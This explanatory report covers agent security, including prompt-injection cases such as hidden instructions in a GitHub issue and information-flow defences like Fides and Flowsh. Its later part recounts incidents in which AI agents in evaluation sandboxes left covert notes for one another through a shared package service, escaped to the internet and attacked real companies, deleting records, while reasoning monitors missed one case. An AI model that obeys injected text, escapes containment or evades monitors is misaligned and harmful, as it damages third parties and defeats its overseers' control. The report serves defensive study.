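Separate browser profiles keep the cookies, extensions and saved passwords for work apart from those for AI use. If no one has logged in to the personnel system from the AI profile, an agent running there has no session to misuse. An auditor can confirm that AI features are turned off in the work profile and that the personnel system blocks logins from any other profile. If it doesn't block them, the separation depends on the employee opening the right window every time. Both profiles also share the laptop's clipboard.

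A company email address does not reliably show that an employee is using a company service. LayerX found that 14% of conversations under a company email address used a personal licence. An auditor who checked only the address would wrongly count those conversations as managed, so the auditor needs the provider's list of licensed accounts.

**Remote browsers** run web pages on a server and send the employee only a picture of them. They are good at keeping malicious software off the laptop, and administrators can block copying in and out. An auditor can test both protections and check on the network that AI websites can be reached only through the remote browser. But if an employee logs in to the mailbox and opens a stranger's page in the same remote browser, an agent running there can carry data between them as easily as on a laptop. An assistant on the laptop that records the screen can also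 read the picture, as it can with the virtual desktops that defence contractors use. Isolation is much stronger if the agent has its own remote browser with no logins, and the server deletes that browser after each task.

Atlas offers a **logged-out mode**, in which the agent browses without the user's cookies. Brave demonstrated the theft of a password from a user's email, which this mode would have prevented because the agent would have reached only a login page. An auditor can test the mode by asking the agent to open the mailbox, and should also try internal websites, because some let in anyone on the company network without a login. Unless an administrator can force the mode on, the employee decides when to use it, and will be tempted to turn it off for tasks that involve confidential systems. The mode also doesn't protect text the employee pastes into the agent's instructions.

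**Confirmation prompts** ask the user before the agent does something risky, such as sending an email or buying something. An auditor can attempt each kind of action and see whether the prompt appears. Too many prompts will teach people to click through them. Wang and colleagues propose asking only when data is about to cross from one origin to another, which they detect by tracking labels on the data. In BrowserOS, this removed every leak in their test and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%. They assumed the user would refuse the transfer, and an auditor can't tell from a log of approvals whether a real user read the warning first. A company could estimate this by staging a few transfers that nobody should approve and counting how many employees approve them, much like the fake phishing emails many companies already send their staff.

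## Information flow control for agents: Microsoft's Fides

Wang and colleagues stopped the leaks in their BrowserOS tests by labeling data and tracking the labels from one website to another. The general method, *information flow control*, dates from the 1970s. Software labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as programs use the data, and blocks any action the label forbids.

A permission can only allow or block an agent's access to the redundancy list. Labels could let the agent read the list and save a sorted copy for the personnel manager, but stop it from emailing the names to anyone else. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an agent that Microsoft researchers built to work this way.

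### Denning's lattice

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave the method its mathematical basis in 1976 by arranging labels in a *lattice*. A lattice has an order, written ⊑, where a ⊑ b means that data labeled a may flow to a place labeled b. It also has a *join*, written ⊔, which gives the label for data made from two sources. The label a ⊔ b is the least restrictive one that is at least as restrictive as both a and b.

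The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, public (L) and secret (H), with L ⊑ H. Since L ⊔ H = H, a summary of a public web page and a secret memo is secret. Integrity works the same way with trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Trusted data may flow into untrusted places but not the reverse, so T ⊑ U, and anything made from both is untrusted.

In an office, a more useful confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Data with reader list S may flow to a group R if everyone in R is on the list, and the join of two lists is their intersection:

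{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

In Microsoft's example, an assistant working in Alex's inbox might put Priya's sales figures into a reply to Marco. Priya's email has the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. A reply that draws on both has the label {Alex}, so the assistant must not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reply's label would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send it.

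Fides gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. For example, (U, {Alex}) marks untrusted data that only Alex may read. When data are combined, Fides combines each type of label separately. Before the agent calls a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against two rules. The permitted-readers rule lets the agent send data only to people on that data's reader list. The trusted-action rule lets the agent take a consequential action, such as paying money or changing a password, only on the basis of trusted input.

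The permitted-readers rule limits what a prompt injection can achieve, but doesn't prevent one. For email and chat messages, Costa and colleagues let the agent proceed if either rule is satisfied. A user can then deliberately send a secret to somebody new, as long as nothing untrusted could have prompted the decision. Security researchers call this *robust declassification*.

### One email request, step by step

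In Costa and colleagues' opening example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. An attacker has sent the user an email telling the agent to forward a message to an outside address.

Suppose the agent finds two emails. Both are untrusted (U) because anyone can write anything in an email. A colleague sent a progress report to the user and the manager, so its label is (U, {user, colleague, manager}). The attacker's email went only to the user, so its label is (U, {user, attacker}). The join of the two labels is (U, {user}).

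The table follows the labels through an agent that reads the emails directly and through Fides.

| Step | Agent that reads the emails | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| User makes the request | Context: (T, everyone) | Context: (T, everyone) |
| Agent fetches the emails | Context: (U, {user}) | Context: (T, everyone). Hidden emails: (U, {user}) |
| Agent summarises them | Context: (U, {user}) | Context: (T, everyone). Hidden summary: (U, {user}) |
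| Agent tries to send the summary to the manager | Request: (U, {user}). Blocked | Request: (T, everyone). Message: (U, {user}). Allowed |

Once the emails are in the first agent's context, everything it writes has the label (U, {user}). The software blocks the attacker's request because its label is untrusted and the attacker is not on the reader list. This prevents the theft, but the user's task also fails, because the summary for the manager is untrusted too and the manager is not on the list either.

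Fides can complete the task because its main model is never given the emails. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come only from the user's request, so they are trusted. The software therefore allows the message even though the manager isn't on the summary's reader list.

The attacker can still spoil the summary but can't change who receives it. Another model has to read the emails to write the summary, and an injected instruction might make that model leave everything out.

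### Hidden variables and the quarantined model

Fides hides data in *variables*, which are named storage slots. When a tool returns something whose label would make the context more restricted, Fides stores it in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. It can also hide just part of a result, such as an email's subject and body, and leave the trusted fields visible. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what it contains.

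If the task requires reading the hidden text, Fides sends it to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. The quarantined model's answer goes into another variable, whose label is the join of the labels of everything the model used.

Some tasks can't continue until the main model has more information. A user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The main model queries the quarantined model about whether there is a request, and the software restricts the answer to true or false before revealing it to the main model. If it is true, the main model has the meeting's details extracted into a variable and passes them to the calendar without reading them.

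An attacker who controls an email can influence that answer, but a single true or false is too small to carry new instructions. A choice from a list of three tasks holds at most about 1.6 bits, while free text has no fixed limit. Fides can include the type of answer in the label, so an administrator can accept an untrusted true or false where untrusted text would be too risky.

The limit applies to each answer, so it weakens if the agent makes many queries. The main model could extract an entire 256-bit encryption key with 256 yes-or-no queries. To prevent such leaks, an administrator would also have to limit the number of queries.

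The main model can also open a variable in full. Its context then takes on the variable's label, and the two rules restrict everything the model does afterwards.

### Google DeepMind's CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also separates planning from reading untrusted data. Its main model writes the plan as a program. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an interpreter then runs that program and enforces the policy. For the email request, the program would fetch the emails, have them summarised and send the result, and nothing in an email could add a step.

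Fides differs from CaMeL mainly in how much the plan can change. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what tools return while it runs, whereas Fides can read a variable's contents and revise its plan. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the right tools depend on what the list says. Fides can read the list and continue, but reading it makes the context untrusted, so Fides may not be allowed to do much of what the list requires.

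### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, using an attack written by someone who knows the agent's tools. They averaged the results over five runs.

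With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. The best earlier defence tested, which has the model discard tools it won't need before it starts, let 20 through. Fides let 21 through with its rules switched off and none with them on. An agent with labels and rules but no hidden variables also stopped every attack, so the rules provide the security. The variables let the agent do more while the rules are on.

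AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against the full system. Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and excluded cases where the software had blocked the attacker's action, where the policy allowed it as harmless, or where the attack only changed the wording of an answer. Excluding the last kind is fair given what the rules are for, but an attacker could still get the agent to recommend a particular hotel.

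Security came at a considerable cost in completed tasks, shown here as the average across the four settings when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | GPT-4o | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84% | 84% |
| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 42% | 44% |
| Fides with rules | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which fits the result for o1 with the rules switched off, where Fides was only 6.3 percentage points behind the unprotected agent. With the rules on, the gap was 23 points. Much of that gap was intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action rule forbids. A real customer, though, might well want the agent to pay a bill this way.

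Kolluri and colleagues consider CaMeL comparable to Fides in scope and guarantees. Citing the papers on both systems, they report a loss of up to 30% in completed AgentDojo tasks.

The perfect security score depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels were therefore correct for every attack in the test. The score is good evidence that the software enforces labels properly, but a company wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use.

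The rules in the test were also looser than those above. For payments, the software checked whether the decision to pay was trusted, but not whether the account number was. If a user asked the agent to pay an invoice that an attacker had altered, the agent could pass the attacker's account number to the bank in a variable. An administrator can require trusted account numbers too, but then the agent can't pay an invoice from an untrusted email without help.

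### What Fides guarantees

The property that Costa and colleagues prove things about is *explicit secrecy*. Take one particular sequence of steps by the agent, and let g be its combined effect on the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of that data which are the same in everything public but may differ in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) are also the same in everything public.

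So if the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets doesn't change anything an outsider can see. This is weaker than noninterference, the property proved for seL4, because it doesn't cover what the agent's choice of steps can reveal. If an agent calls one tool when Jones is on the redundancy list and a different tool when Jones isn't, someone who can see which tool ran may learn about Jones. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because noninterference would, in effect, forbid the agent to do anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

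The guarantee also assumes that the user's request, the agent's settings and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover attacks hidden in tool descriptions. It assumes that the labels and rules are correct, and that an attacker can plant text in the data and see the effects of some tool calls but can't see the model's inputs or outputs. The analysis excludes the timing and length of network messages, which reveal conversation topics in some chat services.

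The mathematics in Fides describes a simplified model of the agent's loop, whereas the seL4 proof covers the kernel's actual C code. An inspector assessing a product based on Fides would still need to check that its code follows the model and that every tool call passes through the software that applies the rules.

### Label creep

As an agent works, its context label can become more restricted but never less, unless somebody makes an exception. Suppose one agent makes 20 tool calls and the fifth reads a secret. That call and the 15 after it all carry the secret label, even if most of them have nothing to do with the secret. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measure the loss as

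loss = calls with the secret label ÷ all calls = 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80.

This problem, called *label creep*, is worse for language models than for ordinary programs, because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs, so eventually every piece of data is "labeled as 'everything'" and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

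A loss of 0.80 means that 80% of the calls are at risk of being blocked. The software may block fewer, because the agent can still save a file in a confidential folder or write to someone who is allowed to read the secret.

Splitting the work among several agents can reduce the loss. If only calls five, six and seven need the secret, a separate agent could make those three, and the loss would fall to 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15.

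In a November 2026 simulation, Gregory and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested the limits of such designs. They generated over 9,000 abstract tasks, each a set of tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others, and divided the calls among agents in different networks. The simulation used no language model and only tracked the labels. Any agent that received secret material, or passed it on, kept the secret label for the rest of the task.

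The layout of the network mattered because agents that only relay messages can pick up the secret label. In a star, every message between two agents goes through a hub, so the hub soon has the label and spreads it with whatever it relays next. If every agent has a direct link to every other, no bystander picks up the label. Across nine networks, those with a larger share of the possible links tended to have smaller losses. The rank correlation between this share, called density, and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always had a smaller loss.

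Nine networks are a small sample, and the effect of the layout was also fairly small. When four of the 20 calls read a secret, the star's loss was about 5 percentage points higher than an ideal network's, and the ring's was about 3 points higher. Using more agents also helped, but it creates more links to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. Giving all the secret calls to a few agents reduced the loss in every network.

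Even the ideal network, which had a direct link wherever one agent needed another's result and no other links, had a substantial loss. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't remove the problem and that agents will need some way to lower labels safely. Some loss was inevitable in their simulation because it had no way to lower a label. But the conclusion should also hold for real agents, because a call that needs the secret will carry its label however the work is divided.

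### Asking people less often

One way to lower a label is to ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of Fides designed to ask as rarely as possible. They give the main model the labels and rules, and make it write a plan before it opens any variable, to keep it from reading untrusted text it doesn't need.

Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential action. The user would have to approve all ten actions if the agent read the email without endorsement, but only one approval is needed if the user endorses the email first.

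Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks that it completed. These were the results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with any number of approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

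The benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for Fides, and completed fewer tasks without any approvals. It also cost more, at about 4 to 6 cents per task, compared with roughly 1.5 to 3 cents for Fides.

The researchers also tried Prudentia on WASP, a test for agents that use websites. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, while none worked against Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But these tasks were easy to protect because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the main model never had to read what strangers had written.

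### Flowsh and the command line

Fides works best with tools that have a clear purpose, such as sending an email. Programming agents do much of their work through a *shell*, where they type commands that run other programs. A short command can start a program that reads hundreds of files and contacts several websites, so software can't reliably predict from its text what the command will do.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a shell that watches what each command does as it runs. Flowsh records every file the command opens and every site it contacts, and adds their labels to the command's own:

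command's label = agent's context ⊔ files opened ⊔ sites contacted.

Flowsh holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command has finished, and applies them only if the rules allow it or the user approves. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the address can contain a secret. Flowsh stores labels with the files, so the labels are still there when another agent opens a file later.

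Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 17 office and programming tasks of their own and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public set. They ran every test three times and compared Flowsh with a shell that allows any command. Where the table mentions approvals, Flowsh requested approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

| Result | Permissive shell | Flowsh |
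|---|---|---|
| Own tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Own tasks completed, no approvals available | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approvals available | 77.9% | 61.8% |
| Successful attacks, no approvals available | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

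The researchers made the attack test severe by giving the attacker full control of the model's output as soon as the attacker's text reached the model. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists prompt injection, and it should still apply when the model changes. This is an advantage over tests that only count how often a particular model is fooled.

Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of the researchers' own tasks that used only trusted data or only public data, but just 6 of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and confidential data. Many office tasks involve both, such as answering a customer's email using an internal price list. For these, a company would have to choose between having someone approve the agent's actions and not using the agent.

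Flowsh also made the agent slower. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer than with the permissive shell.

### Labels for connected tools

Agents increasingly reach outside services through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A service runs an MCP server, which gives the agent a list of tools with instructions for using them. The protocol doesn't require labels on results, so an agent generally can't reliably tell whether a result is secret or who wrote it.

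Researchers demonstrated the danger with GitHub's MCP server. A stranger posts a problem report containing hidden instructions on a user's public software project. When the user asks an agent to deal with open reports, the agent follows the instructions and uses permissions it already has to read the user's private projects and publish details from them.

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the server's results. Content from public projects is labeled public and untrusted, and content from private projects is labeled private and trusted. Once an agent has read both, its context is private and untrusted, and the rules stop it from posting publicly. Microsoft also published a *gateway*, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and adds labels for services that don't supply them. Its example rule for the chat program Teams lets the agent post to any channel if the agent's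 context is trusted. If the context is untrusted, the software looks up who is in the channel and asks the user before the agent posts anything that a member isn't allowed to read. Microsoft has released these tools as prototypes and reports no measurements of how well they work.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes a simpler gateway called SAMOS. It labels each tool, rather than each piece of data, as high or low in confidentiality. In a case study of the GitHub attack, the session becomes "low" when the agent reads the public report, and the gateway then blocks it from opening a private project.

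SAMOS is easier to set up than data labels, but it is crude. An agent that has read a public report can't consult private code, even to give its owner a private answer. A tool that can open both public and private projects has no single correct label, so its maker must either split it in two or have it report what it opened. One case study is also little evidence of how SAMOS would handle other attacks.

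### Who assigns the labels

Because all these systems apply their rules reliably, a wrong label consistently leads to a wrong decision. Missing labels are also a problem, as they are in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Flowsh can be configured to treat an unlabelled file as untrusted and readable only by the user. This is safer, but the user will have to approve more actions until someone labels the files properly.

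Nobody could label every email and file by hand, so the systems mostly infer labels from where the data came from. Fides takes an email's readers from its list of addresses, although the sender may have shared the contents more widely. SAMOS relies on toolmakers and administrators to do the labeling, which Ntousakis names as its main limitation. Microsoft suggests using the short descriptions that MCP servers already give of their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. An administrator would then rely on each toolmaker to describe its tool honestly and correctly.

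Wrongly labeling data as trusted is particularly dangerous when an action has to satisfy only one of the two rules, because the mistake then disables both. Suppose a programmer copies a stranger's code, including a hidden instruction, into a private project. GitHub's server labels the contents of private projects as trusted, so the agent's context stays trusted after it reads the code. Robust declassification then allows the agent to send private data to anyone, and the hidden instruction can make it do so.

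The same thing can happen without an attacker. In Alex's inbox, the software stops the reply to Marco partly because emails count as untrusted. If an administrator trusted all email from colleagues, the context would stay trusted. Microsoft's example rule for Teams, applied to email, would then let the assistant send Marco the sales figures without asking Alex.

An auditor can pass a labeled test document through each tool to check that the output keeps the label and that the software blocks sending it to a forbidden recipient. As with classification tags in a search index, this test won't find real documents that have the wrong label.

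### Who may lower a label

At a cross-domain guard, a human reviewer may decide whether to release a message. With an agent, the user usually makes that decision, and has a reason to approve because they are waiting for the task to finish. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of its permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

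Fewer requests should help. In 39 of 45 attacks on Flowsh, the first request the user would have seen was for the attack itself. But Kim and colleagues simulated a perfect approver, who refused everything the attacker had influenced and allowed everything else. They haven't tested whether real people make better decisions with the information Flowsh can show them. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that users would decide correctly.

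Endorsement makes a wrong decision more harmful. A user who endorses the email with ten jobs might not notice an instruction hidden further down. The agent would then treat that instruction as trusted and could act on it without further approval. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar one-step approval for lowering confidentiality labels, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Prudentia instead prompts the user about each disclosure separately.

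Costa and colleagues suggest that software could also make the decision, marking a document as trusted after scanning it for prompt injections. Such scanners miss some attacks, so this would bring back the uncertainty that the labels were meant to remove. A digital signature is better evidence of where a document came from, but as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, it doesn't show that the contents are safe.

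### Paths outside the tracking

Flowsh closes some untracked paths by ending every program a command started once the command finishes, and by blocking types of network traffic it can't inspect. Of its 86 failed runs on Terminal-Bench with approvals, 21 failed because the task needed a program, such as a server, to keep running after a command finished. Programs outside Flowsh can still change the labels on files, and Kim and colleagues assume that those programs are trustworthy.

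Labels can also disappear when data passes through another service. Suppose an agent saves notes on the redundancy list to the company's internal wiki, with the user's approval, and another agent later reads the page. Flowsh labels web content by the site it comes from, and in its example settings everything from an ordinary website is public. The second agent therefore receives the notes without their secret label and is allowed to send them to anyone. An administrator can prevent this by giving the wiki its own label, but must know that agents store secrets there.

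## Two AI test environments that were believed to be sealed

Flowsh can lose track of data that passes through a shared service such as a company wiki, and an agent can also use such a service to get past a network boundary. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left one of its test environments this way and broken into another company's systems. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three real organisations from test environments that were online by mistake. Both companies had believed the models could not reach the internet.

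Both companies were measuring how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical test, the model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The results help the company decide which safeguards the model needs before release.

### The two boundaries

OpenAI ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The agents in the cyberattack tests had no direct internet access, but they sometimes needed to install software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they could get it from a package service on the company's own network. The service fetched software from the internet and kept copies, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Another company, JFrog, had written the service's software, but OpenAI ran the service and was responsible for the boundary.

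OpenAI required its agents to stay off the internet and, in most tests, isolated from one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The package service weakened both boundaries because it had its own internet connection and agents in separate tests could all reach it. Agents left notes for each other there, making it a covert storage channel. The service also became a transitive path to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July agents used it to compromise parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

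In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and mentioned the package service in the same sentence. This exception to the isolation was part of the design, so an inspector could have found it by reading a description of the network.

Anthropic's tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic told each model in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online and nothing blocked that access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed.

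Either company could have checked the connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some realistic tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. When a supplier provides access for only some tests, a customer can easily assume, wrongly, that a particular test is offline. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup with its customers.

The false statement may have made the failure worse, because a model told it is offline can treat a real company as part of the exercise. In one test, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real website. Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this one because the site was little known. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and reached a database of production data. Anthropic added in a September follow-up that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted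 records, so the failure harmed both confidentiality and integrity.

### Why some safeguards were off

Released models come with classifiers, programs that detect and block attempted cyberattacks. Both companies turned these off for the tests. With them on, a low score might show only that the classifiers worked, and the company would not learn what the model could do for someone who got around them. Anthropic's models kept their safety training. Anthropic acknowledged that running without the other safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

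OpenAI also left out protections that would have interfered less with the measurement. It already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert also might not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had already received two without ending the tests for good.

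Monitoring a model's reasoning can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on records of its own incidents, and they missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI published a detailed chronology, which makes it possible to compare what staff noticed with what they did:

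| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging notes and some forbidden internet access | The tests continued |
| 27 June | An alert flagged unusual scanning of the research network, and staff traced it to a cyberattack test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
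| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Cyberattack tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the package service's accounts | Staff investigated, began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July |

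OpenAI's later investigation found that an agent had first written an unexpected file to the package service on 20 April, 90 days before the alert that exposed the problem.

By 27 June, the OpenAI staff who investigated that alert understood that agents were exchanging notes through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the notes or understand their importance. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have found the activity unremarkable, since hacking is expected in a hacking test. Irregular had a similar difficulty with its own logs, because ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model is meant to do.

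On 5 July the security team treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known weaknesses and restricted the requests agents could make. These repairs were sensible, but the agents could still reach an internet-connected service, so their isolation depended on that service having no other serious flaws.

A short test of the repair could have been misleading. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but another attempt succeeded about 35 hours later.

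OpenAI concluded that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings had contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules about which teams must respond and who can stop a test.

### Anthropic's search of old tests

On 23 July, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing records of its own tests. Anthropic stopped all its cyberattack tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. Of 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have obtained internet access, six had led to attacks on real systems. The earliest was in April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

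Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before the incidents, Anthropic mostly used automated reviews of a sample of its test records. A review of a random 1% of these runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Irregular reports that the attacks usually began late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

Anthropic's full review missed some runs, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the known total to seven runs in four incidents. The review had covered the runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access, but its mistaken beliefs about internet access had caused the incidents.

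Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other work. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much better evidence than the first review, though it still depends on the software recognising internet access and on Claude judging the records correctly.

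Anthropic also changed its view of the models' behaviour. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. In September it concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most replays, so it may have stopped originally by luck. An organisation therefore can't rely on a model to notice that a boundary is missing and act as if it were there.

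Other companies have had similar failures. Irregular says the problem in its environment affected a few of its customers. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Checking every path beforehand

Anthropic believes that carefully validating all internet paths before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. This could have been quick for Irregular's environments. A tester would log in to each machine the model could use, including any it was supposed to break into, and try to contact an outside server that the tester controlled, using each type of network traffic. The tester would then check the server's log to confirm that nothing had arrived.

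On a machine with open internet access, the first attempt would probably have succeeded. This check examines the connection rather than the model's behaviour, so it can find a fault even if that fault leads to an attack only once in 23,500 runs. The check needs repeating because people change settings and rebuild machines. A tester also has to recheck whether any invented company name matches a real one, because people register new websites every day.

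The same check would have given a false sense of security at OpenAI, because a direct attempt to contact an outside server would have failed as intended. To find a transitive path, the tester lists every service the agent can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the final list, the agent may have a path to it. At OpenAI, the search would have needed only two steps, from the agent to the package service and from there to the internet.

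It is much harder to establish whether an agent can make such a service carry anything other than software packages, because that depends on flaws in the service, including ones nobody has found yet. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. The list would still have shown how much depended on one piece of another company's software. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages in beforehand and disconnected the service from the internet. That would have made the tests less convenient, because an agent could not have installed anything its developers had not anticipated.

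Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks its testing partners to go beyond ordinary checks and have the model look for a way out of the sandbox before the real test. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a better test because it uses the same abilities that the sandbox will have to contain later. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because the real test may involve thousands of runs.

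Anthropic also wants partners to confirm that each task can be solved within the permitted environment. An agent that can't solve its task by permitted means has more reason to try to get past the environment's limits. OpenAI's experience supports this precaution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to each other.

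### A specification for test environments

Together, the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August form a fairly complete specification. The last column of this table suggests how an auditor could check each requirement:

| Requirement | What it means | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent network layers | The sandbox and the surrounding network each block outside connections, and the agent can't change either | Turn off one layer during a supervised trial and confirm that the other still blocks a connection |
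| Virtual machines | Untrusted code runs in a virtual machine that limits its access to the underlying computer | Place a marked file on the underlying computer and try to read it from inside |
| Hardened shared services | No service that the agent can reach offers a less protected route out | List each service's own connections, and confirm that workloads don't share credentials |
| Continuous testing | Automated tools keep attacking the boundary, including after changes | Open a harmless path without warning and time how long the tools take to find it |
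| Rapid shutdown | Staff can stop every run of a particular test or type of agent at once | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |

The layers help much less if they can fail together. If each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing during a test, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail about once in 10,000 tests. But if both allow traffic to the same package service, one flaw in that service can defeat both. After the incident, OpenAI removed the service from this environment.

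Under OpenAI's new shutdown rule, staff receive the most severe alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would probably have stopped the test if someone had classed the alert as that severe. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a little over three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, so staff would have had enough time to act.

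In August, several of these measures were unfinished. OpenAI was still developing the tools to stop all runs of a test at once and was still isolating or replacing some shared services. Anthropic had already introduced a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Its review of recent internal tests found several more misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though none of these cases had compromised outside systems.

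Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to similar practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the organisation must verify this before every test. Testers should tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. As with defence contractors, a commitment is weak evidence unless someone checks it, and Anthropic has promised to check its suppliers more rigorously.

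### What outsiders can verify

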